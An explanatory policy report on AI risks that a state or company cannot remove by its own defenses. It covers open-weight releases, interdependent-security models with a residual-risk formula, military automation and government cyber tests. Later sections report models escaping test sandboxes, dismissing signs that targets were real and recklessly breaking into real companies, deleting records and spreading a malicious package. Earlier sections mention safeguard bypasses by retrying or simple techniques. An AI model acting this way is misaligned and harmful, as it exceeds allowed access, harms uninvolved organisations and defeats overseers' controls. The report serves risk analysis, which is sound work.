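# AI risks that one party's defenses cannot reach on their own

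## What one party can defend by itself, and how to tell which risks remain

A state or company can suffer harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that it builds or uses itself, and from systems that others build or use, often in countries where it has no authority. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, that a good AI strategy keeps down the costs of AI incidents "both from its own use and from AI use by others". Governments have much more control over their own use. They can order their agencies to stop using a model, but they cannot order a laboratory abroad to stop building one. They can prepare for what that laboratory might do, but it is not obvious how much preparation would protect them.

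A party here is a state, or in some cases a company, that decides for itself how to build, use and defend against AI. A unilateral defense is a protective measure that a party can take without any rival's consent or cooperation, even if allies help. For example, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) want the United States to assess AI threats and build countermeasures with friendly governments. This program counts as unilateral because it needs no cooperation from China.

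### Basic terms, and who builds the strongest systems

Much of the vocabulary comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The report uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI, where a "general-purpose" system is one that can handle many kinds of task. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on websites or delegate parts of the work to other agents.

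Deployment here means any use of a system, including use inside the company that built it, use by an army, and release to the public, since any of these can hurt outsiders. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A cyberweapon that does exactly what its government wants is therefore not misaligned, however much it harms another country.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on private machines, and the developer can never recall it. Its safeguards are also weak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally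 refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on December 3, with 368 points on an index for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI had used a different index and measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models. These figures compare only public releases, and Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with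 private models.

Computing power is distributed more unevenly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Still, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts the three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese developers. For a government worried about decisions made elsewhere, the number of strong developers may matter more than which ones lead, because any one of them could release a model carelessly.

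### The main defenses and what they act on

Some defenses a party can mount alone change its own conduct. Others reduce the damage it suffers when something goes wrong, whoever is at fault. A few act on an attacker who has reached its networks. These categories overlap a little, but they help show where a defense stops working.

A developer can act on its own to secure its model weights, so that thieves cannot turn its work into a weapon, but current practice falls well short. On RAND's five-level scale for this kind of security, level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but cannot reliably keep out skilled government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*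 (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. A few days before these reports, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

Better security for a model's weights would not stop distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The developer needs a customer's access to the stronger model, but not its weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say six China-based firms have done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

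Testing a model before release can also change a party's own conduct, provided the party can act on the result. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, and so released them with additional safeguards. These tests are getting harder to trust, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Governments also test models they do not control. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 days before its weights were due to be published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. The two governments could use the result to gauge their own exposure, but neither had a say in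 Moonshot's release.

Finding and patching software flaws reduces exposure, and AI can do much of the finding. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations a restricted model to help secure their own software. DARPA, the US defense research agency, is also trying to address the causes of flaws. Its TRACTOR project aims to translate programs from the old language C into Rust, which is designed to prevent the memory errors that attackers often exploit.

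A patch protects only the people who have installed it, and it can help attackers target everyone else. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before the update reaches users. An attacker can compare the code before and after the fix, work out what the flaw was, and write an attack that works on anyone who hasn't updated. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The number of flaws is also a problem. In October 2026, so many critical flaws came to light that people began to speak of "Black October", and handling them strained the specialists who respond to such emergencies. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, interprets the strain as a sign that the system is working, which is one possible reading.

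Hardening power and water systems likewise reduces exposure. An operator can take pumps and circuit breakers off the internet, keep manual controls in working order and store spare parts. If an attack still comes, fewer people lose their supply, and for less time. Funding for societal resilience in general remains small. AISI has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects that safeguard societal systems, up to £4 million in total, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. Bengio and colleagues give these figures and report that many resilience measures are at an early stage or lack any systematic evaluation. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how well those measures would work.

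Detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling medical countermeasures reduce exposure to disease. Laboratories can find traces of a virus in sewage before many patients reach a hospital, and stockpiled masks, drugs and vaccines let doctors act before factories can meet demand. Both measures work whether the virus came from an animal or from a terrorist who used an AI model. The US government has kept a national stockpile since 1999, but Zelikow and colleagues judged in December 2024 that the country was still poorly prepared for biological dangers, even after COVID-19, and they expected AI to make those dangers worse.

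Using AI to monitor for attacks acts on the attacker directly. Software learns what ordinary logins and traffic look like on a network, flags departures from the pattern, and can cut off a suspect machine before a person has read the alert. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organizations to use AI-enhanced defenses. It is unclear how much such monitoring helps against an AI attacker, because the best public tests don't include it. One AISI test uses an imitation corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model through step 11 and then stalled. But the test has no live defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas on a well-defended network each step would also be a chance to catch the intruder.

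Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has built a program around defenses that reduce exposure. In *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and should prefer those that do not hand more power to a central authority. The program covers physical, biological, cyber and information defense. Buterin illustrates it with an imagined pandemic in 2042, in which air filters are already slowing the virus when cheap air testers begin to detect it. About 60% of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which brings each infected person's average number of new infections below one. The outbreak dies away without anyone having to find or stop whoever was responsible. The objection Buterin found most compelling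 came from the AI safety community: if very powerful AI is only a few years off, there is no time to build these defenses, and someone must also slow the dangerous technology down. In reply, Buterin favors legal liability first, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, and would support a temporary worldwide cut in computing power if liability proved too weak.

### The test for residual risk

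A party has a residual risk if, even with its own defenses as good as they can be, a serious risk remains whose size depends on someone else's choice. The next section gives a formula for residual risk.

The supposition excludes risks that come from neglect. Two leading laboratories may be open to theft by foreign governments, which is alarming, but much of that gap is for the companies and Washington to close, so for this test we treat it as closed. "As good as they can be" means the best that money, skill and law at home could achieve, which still leaves undiscovered flaws and employees whom a good liar can fool. The condition about someone else's choice excludes solar storms, which can also bring down a power grid but which no rival can decide to call off. A positive answer shows only that more spending at home will not eliminate the risk, not that an agreement with the rival would work.

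A party can fix a flaw in its own software by itself. If a water utility finds a hole in a program that its staff wrote and closes it on every machine the same night, hackers abroad may be as keen to get in as before, but their choice no longer affects what happens by that route. Lee's Firefox result does not change this conclusion, because Mozilla, the browser's maker, can shorten the delay between a public fix and an update without asking anyone.

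A country's own defenses cannot remove all the risk from a model released by a foreign laboratory. The British and American institutes could measure Kimi K3, and had the result been worse, they could have told hospitals and banks to strengthen their defenses faster. But Moonshot decided how capable the model would be, what safeguards it would have and when to release its weights, and it cannot undo the release. Even the best defenses let some attacks through, and how many depends partly on how strong the attacker's model is. American releases create the same problem for other countries. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, that was a foreign release for China, and a country such as Brazil had no say over either company.

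Defenders with a long enough head start might be able to make such a release harmless. AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months in mid-2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later put the gap for GLM 5.3 near the top of that range. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models have about that long to prepare before similar abilities are free to download.

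The last case is a failure of a service that both sides use. Suppose banks in two rival countries rent computers from the same cloud company, and a badly supervised AI agent in one of the countries brings it down. Each bank can keep copies of its records elsewhere and practice working without the service. These steps will shorten the disruption but won't make failures rarer, because how often the service fails depends on its operator and on everyone else who connects to it. Jackson borrows an argument from Charles Perrow, a scholar of industrial accidents, that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. Fast-acting agents make such systems even harder to control. The answer is yes again, but the rival's position differs from Moonshot's because its own banks are down too, which gives it a reason to be careful apart from anyone else's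 safety.

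## How one party's safety depends on the choices of others

How much of a risk a party can remove by itself depends on how everyone's efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways efforts can combine, which Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains with city walls. If the whole city works on one wall, whose strength depends on the sum of everyone's work, protection depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest part, protection depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the best shot, and whoever builds that wall protects everyone.

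Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, takes international examples of three kinds of problem from Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of most large countries, since each can cut only its own emissions, though a country as small as Monaco could stay out without much effect. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the disease survives if one country fails to stop it. Building a system to deflect an asteroid is the only one of the three that a single country with the means could do alone.

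In Varian's model, who sets the level of protection depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When protection depends on the sum of their efforts (total effort) or on the largest single effort (best shot), the party that gains most relative to its costs makes all the effort and the others free ride. For total effort, this holds only because Varian puts no limit on how much one party can contribute. When protection depends on the smallest effort (weakest link), the party that gains least relative to its costs sets the level, and no other party benefits from exceeding it. Adding parties therefore tends to make total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable.

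Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. A player who shirks in a weakest-link game loses its own protection too, which gives it a reason to contribute. That reason is weaker for a party that underestimates the danger.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Western and Chinese authors, applies the same distinction to AI. Its total-effort example is joint work on standards for assessing safety. Its weakest-link example is basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. Its best-shot example is a technical breakthrough, perhaps in formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification.

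Discovering a safety method is a best-shot problem, which one party can solve alone, but getting it adopted is closer to a weakest-link problem. A laboratory that learned how to align its systems reliably could publish the method, but its rivals would still have to adopt it and use it correctly. The discoverer may also prefer not to share it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes AI more capable, which gives a leading power a reason to keep that research secret.

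### Walling in one's own land

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and when the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objects that a resident could build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbor.

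Brooks imagines a square island that two residents share equally, each with two side-lengths of coast to protect with dykes. If resident A also builds a dyke one side-length long across the middle, A stays dry whatever B does, but has to build three side-lengths instead of two. B can then rely on A's inner dyke and build only along the coast, so together they build five side-lengths, where a joint project would have needed four.

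The inner dyke is a unilateral defense in the sense of the previous section. Its reach, d, is the share of harm from other parties' failures that a party's own defenses would stop, from 0 to 1. If d is 0, A is as exposed as if it had no inner dyke, and if d is 1, A can ignore its neighbors. Brooks could assume that A knows how to build a dyke of any height and only has to pay for it, but with AI it is not clear that spending can bring d close to 1.

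B's free benefit is also a problem. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that firms prepare too little for AI failures because preparing benefits many parties while the costs fall on the few who do it. Mengesha also argues that actors cannot mitigate some harms alone, including cyber risks and disinformation cascades. If so, d is well below 1 for those harms, though Mengesha does not try to measure d.

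### The two-airline model

A neighbor's carelessness can also change how much a party spends on its own safety. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with two airlines that each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. In the model, screening stops every bomb in an airline's own bags, but none in bags transferred from the other airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag, which started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

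The model has four quantities:

- p is the probability that an airline without screening loses a plane to a bomb in its own bags.
- q is the probability that an airline without screening passes on a bomb that destroys the other's plane.
- L is the loss if a plane blows up.
- c is the cost of screening.

If both airlines screen, each pays c and loses nothing else. If only A screens, it pays c and still expects to lose qL because of B's bags. If only B screens, A pays nothing for security and expects to lose pL. If neither screens, A expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL, with the factor (1 − p) because a bomb from B adds to the loss only if one in A's own bags has not already destroyed the plane.

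When B screens, A should screen if c is below pL. When B does not, A should screen if c + qL is less than pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. This threshold is lower because A's screening doesn't help if a bomb from B destroys the plane anyway.

Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, which gives thresholds of 200 and 180. Suppose screening costs 185. If B screens, A screens too, because 185 is less than the expected loss of 200 without screening. If B does not screen, neither does A, because its expected cost would be 285 with screening (185 plus an expected loss of 100 from B's bags) and 280 without. B reasons in the same way, so there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither airline wants to leave on its own. Either both screen and pay 185 each, or neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

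Both airlines prefer the first outcome, and each would screen if it trusted the other to screen. Kunreuther and Heal call this a coordination problem. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if screening costs between 200 and 280. At 250, for example, neither airline would screen even if the other did, although both would be better off if both screened. Getting them both to screen would then require changing the payoffs, because trust would not be enough.

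With these numbers, B's carelessness lowers the amount A is willing to pay for screening by only 20, but A still faces an expected loss of 100 after screening its own bags. For a party worried about residual risk, the remaining loss matters more.

The discouragement can get much worse on a computer network, because one infected machine can infect all the others, while a bomb can explode only once. With ten airlines and the same p, q and L, the lower threshold is still about 181. With ten networked computers, it is about 77 by Kunreuther and Heal's formula, and it approaches zero as the network grows. A stolen or published AI model resembles a computer virus more than a bomb, since using it in one attack doesn't use it up. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same mechanism to AI agents in finance and derives a theorem that firms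 deciding separately invest too little in security.

At the time of the paper, one airline, El Al, screened the bags it received from other airlines. If such screening catches a share d of the dangerous bags, the expected loss from an unscreened neighbor falls from qL to (1 − d)qL, or from 100 to 50 at d = 0.5. The lower threshold also rises from 180 to 190, so screening a neighbor's bags makes it more worthwhile for an airline to screen its own.

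A careless neighbor therefore makes A less willing to pay for the safety of its own operations and more willing to pay for an inner dyke, which would be useless if the neighbor were perfectly careful. Vaccination is like the inner dyke in this respect. Kunreuther and Heal note that a person has more reason to get vaccinated if few others do.

### A catastrophe that harms everyone

The worst AI accidents might harm every party, whoever caused them, whereas an airline suffers only from bombs on its own planes. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the theory to parties that differ from one another and to events that can happen only once. It also gives conditions under which a change by some parties leads the rest to follow.

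A simpler calculation is enough to show what d does. Suppose that, over some period, party A has a probability a of causing a catastrophe, and each of n other parties has a probability b. All of these chances are independent. A's defenses give it a probability d of escaping harm from any one of the others' catastrophes. The risk to A is then

R = 1 − (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − d)b]ⁿ

The residual risk is what remains when a is zero and d is as high as A can make it. The table uses illustrative values of a = 10%, b = 5% and n = 4. Nobody has measured the real values.

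| What the parties do | Risk to A |
|---|---|
| Nothing more than now, d = 0 | 26.7% |
| A makes its own AI perfectly safe, d = 0 | 18.5% |
| A does the same, and d = 0.5 | 9.6% |
| A does the same, and d = 0.9 | 2.0% |
| All five halve their own risk, d = 0 | 14.1% |

Although A starts out as the most dangerous of the five builders, making its own AI perfectly safe would remove less than a third of the risk it faces. A country that builds no frontier AI can't reduce its risk this way, and without defenses it faces the full 26.7% risk from the five builders.

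In this formula, A benefits as much from getting the others to halve their risk as from defenses with d = 0.5. The last row of the table is higher than the third only because A halves its own risk in the last row and eliminates it in the third. If A can make its own AI perfectly safe, it needs a d of only about 0.25 to do as well as in the last row. Joint action looks better for the other four, because A's defenses may protect only A, while a cut in everyone's risk helps all five.

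People who disagree about whether unilateral defense is enough thus disagree largely about the size of d. Someone who expects d to be 0.9 can reasonably put most of the money into defenses. If d is 0.2, the residual risk is still 15.1%, and most further improvement has to come from the other parties.

The number of other parties matters nearly as much. If there are forty instead of four, each still at 5%, a d of 0.9 leaves A with a residual risk of 18.2%, about what it faced from four parties when it had no defenses. Four parties over ten years produce the same result if the 5% is an annual figure. Defenses that are adequate against a few parties for a short time may therefore be inadequate as the number of parties or years grows.

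### Shared flaws, uneven defenses and opponents who adapt

The formula treats failures as independent, but AI developers have a lot in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Likely reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

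This kind of similarity can lower the risk in the formula. Suppose the four other parties use such similar methods that either all of them fail or none does. Each still has a 5% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 18.5% to 5%. But A might face four catastrophes at once, which could overwhelm defenses that can handle one.

Similarity does more damage if A's defenses share the flaw. Suppose A has two layers of AI-based defense and each stops 70% of the harm that reaches it. If the layers fail independently, d is 0.91 and the residual risk is 1.8%. If the second misses everything that the first misses, d is only 0.7 and the risk is 5.9%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises this concern about software, where similar models may write, defend and test the code. It cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written separately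 failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also cites tests of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Combining five of the models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

None of this shows how strongly catastrophic failures would be correlated, because a forecasting error is very different from a loss of control. But a party that estimates d by multiplying the success rates of several AI defenses will probably overestimate it.

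A single value of d also hides large differences between harms. Suppose half of the harm from others comes from cyberattacks, against which d is 0.9, and half comes from another source, against which d is 0.1. The average is 0.5, but 90% of the harm that gets through comes from the second source. More spending on cyber defense would achieve little, because it could prevent at most the remaining 10%.

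Expert opinion suggests that some harms would stay serious even if many parties acted to prevent them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including how they would change if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. The experts expected all 24 to become less severe, but still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each and above 10% for five. These are judgments about safeguards adopted by many parties at once, so they don't give a value of d for any single party. If the experts are roughly right, though, a party acting alone should not expect to do better.

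Finally, the formula holds b and d fixed while A builds its defenses. Kunreuther and Heal make the same simplification with p and q, and acknowledge that terrorists may respond to new security measures. An attacker who can choose a method will look for the one against which d is lowest. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, the attacker deliberately operates where the defender's monitoring does not reach. A value of d estimated from accidents or past attacks may therefore be too high for the next deliberate attack.

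Defenders also respond to costs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can pay to find flaws sooner, repair them faster, or both, before an attacker decides whether to attack. If either is cheap enough, the defender buys enough of it to make attacking unprofitable. At intermediate costs, the defender may invest in both and still be attacked. In one such case, the attacker succeeds a third of the time, and the system's expected time compromised falls from 0.5 units to 0.204. If harm is proportional to that time, d is about 0.6. The defender could raise d further, but the extra protection would cost more than it saved.

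Rivals who are not attackers may also react, by taking either more care or less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a game in which a firm that pauses alone can benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid a disaster. In other models, rivals give up safety in order to win. In the earlier case where A's own AI is perfectly safe and d is 0.5, A faced a risk of 9.6%. If A's conduct leads the other four to cut their risk from 5% to 3% each, A's risk falls to 5.9%. If it alarms them into rushing and their risk rises to 8% each, A's risk rises to 15.1%, which is worse than if all five had halved their risk and A had built no defenses.

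## Reckless deployment decisions by rival states

The formula used a single number, b, for the chance that another party causes a catastrophe. That chance depends on a series of events. A government or company deploys a system too early or with too few safeguards, the system does harm or someone misuses it, and the effects cross a border. At each step, an outsider may be able to see what is happening, forbid it or block it. An outsider's chances of doing so differ for a weapon, a model that anyone can download, and a system that runs out of sight in a laboratory or ministry.

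### Military systems and nuclear command

Suppose two rival navies protect their ships with software that identifies threats and responds within seconds. A faulty sensor leads one side's software to jam the other's radar. The other side's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires. Several more exchanges may follow before an officer on either side understands how the fighting began. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to halt two rival navies in this way.

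Either of two rival navies can require an officer's approval before its own ships fire, but this leaves them more exposed if an apparent attack is real. The requirement also controls only one side of an exchange of fire. Each navy has little idea how the other's ships will behave, because satellite images show how many ships and missile silos a country has but not the software inside them.

In a nuclear crisis, a state may not know that its rival's warning system has failed. On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The United States, which would have suffered the retaliation, learned of the episode only years later. It would also have had no say in a Soviet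 decision to give Petrov's job to a computer program.

In Lima on November 16, 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement provides for no inspections and covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software may still sift the warning data, rank the targets and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and a screen showing an attack warning with 98% confidence is formally in control but might do little more than approve the recommendation. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it.

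The best unilateral defense is probably a nuclear force that would survive a first strike, such as missile submarines. A leader who is sure of being able to retaliate after an attack has less reason to act on an alarm immediately. But this only protects a country from its own false alarms. If the rival's warning system fails and the rival launches, no existing missile defense could stop a large attack, so d is close to zero for this harm.

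### Public release, and where a government's orders stop

Governments have much more power over developers at home. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by cutting off every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method minor and objected to the procedure, but agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a clear law.

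The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued. On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1.

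The order worked because American law binds Anthropic and because Anthropic could cut off access to the computers that ran the models. Neither condition applied to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai was preparing to release two months later. Z.ai acknowledges in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On August 14, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It published the weights on August 28.

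Foreign governments could anticipate the release and ask Z.ai to wait longer, but they could not order it to. Once Z.ai had released the weights, it couldn't have recalled them even if Beijing had insisted. Washington could still tell Hugging Face, the New York company whose site hosts a copy, to take it down, but copies would remain on Chinese sites and in private hands.

A government with a large market has some influence over foreign developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have the model withdrawn from the European market. This gives companies with European customers a reason to take care before releasing a model. But these penalties do not stop a criminal outside Europe who has already downloaded the model from using it against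 a European hospital.

#### What government tests have found

In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack. The best American models, running with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

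CAISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 helped to develop attack software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also warned that people who run any open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well these resist cleverly worded requests.

GLM-5.3 was a larger step. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some suspicion. But CAISI's more general warning doesn't depend on that comparison, and CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable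 open-weight model for cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

The tests of GLM-5.3 came too late to influence its release. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, almost three weeks after the release, and Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on October 30. The Japanese tests found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By then the finding could help Japanese defenders prepare but could not affect who had the model.

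#### What Chinese developers and regulators require

Before Z.ai's two-week delay, no Chinese laboratory was known to have publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai says that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a user who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring.

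GLM-5.3's license adds little protection. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This might restrain a large cloud company, but it would do little to restrain a criminal group.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules mainly concern content and exempt developers who don't serve the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory's internal use or much of what happens to Chinese model weights abroad. A national safety framework from September 2025 discusses the misuse of open models and loss of control, but only as guidance.

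### Hidden use, and the 2026 testing incidents

Outsiders may never learn of a system that runs only inside a laboratory or ministry, whereas they usually know about a public release by the day it happens. In 2026 several American developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into real organizations' systems. The developers wanted to measure the models' hacking skill, so they ran them without the safeguards included in the versions customers use.

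Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth, from January. Each time, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. An unreleased research model broke into another company and stopped when it realized the company was real.

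Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped when it identified them as real. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a flaw in one company's systems. The testing firm Irregular had run these evaluations for Anthropic, Google and Meta, so problems at one contractor exposed outsiders to three developers' models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, by contrast, found its own way onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw and then broke into Hugging Face.

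A government tester had a similar failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

These tests harmed organizations that had no part in the decision to run them, and some didn't know they had been harmed. When Anthropic notified the companies in its first three cases on July 27, the earliest incident was about three months old, and neither of the two companies it managed to reach had noticed anything. Google confirmed its incidents on September 18, after a newspaper found out about them. It had decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

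Most of these break-ins would not count as residual risks under the earlier test. The models in Anthropic's first three cases used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the victims could have prevented much of the harm with ordinary security. OpenAI's case is closer to a residual risk, since defenders can't patch a flaw they haven't found. The malicious package falls in between, because the software library's defenses worked but too slowly to protect 15 of its users.

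In July, Anthropic thought that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September, after more thorough analysis, it had concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Google did not consider its own case a sign of misalignment. The cause makes little difference to the victims, because under either explanation they depended on a laboratory's decision to run a model without safeguards in an environment that it had not properly checked.

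These cases became public because a journalist found out or because companies searched their own records, as Anthropic did when it eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts. A military or intelligence agency that made the same mistake would have less reason to look, and much less reason to publish what it found.

### What the no-harm rule and the Chernobyl convention would add

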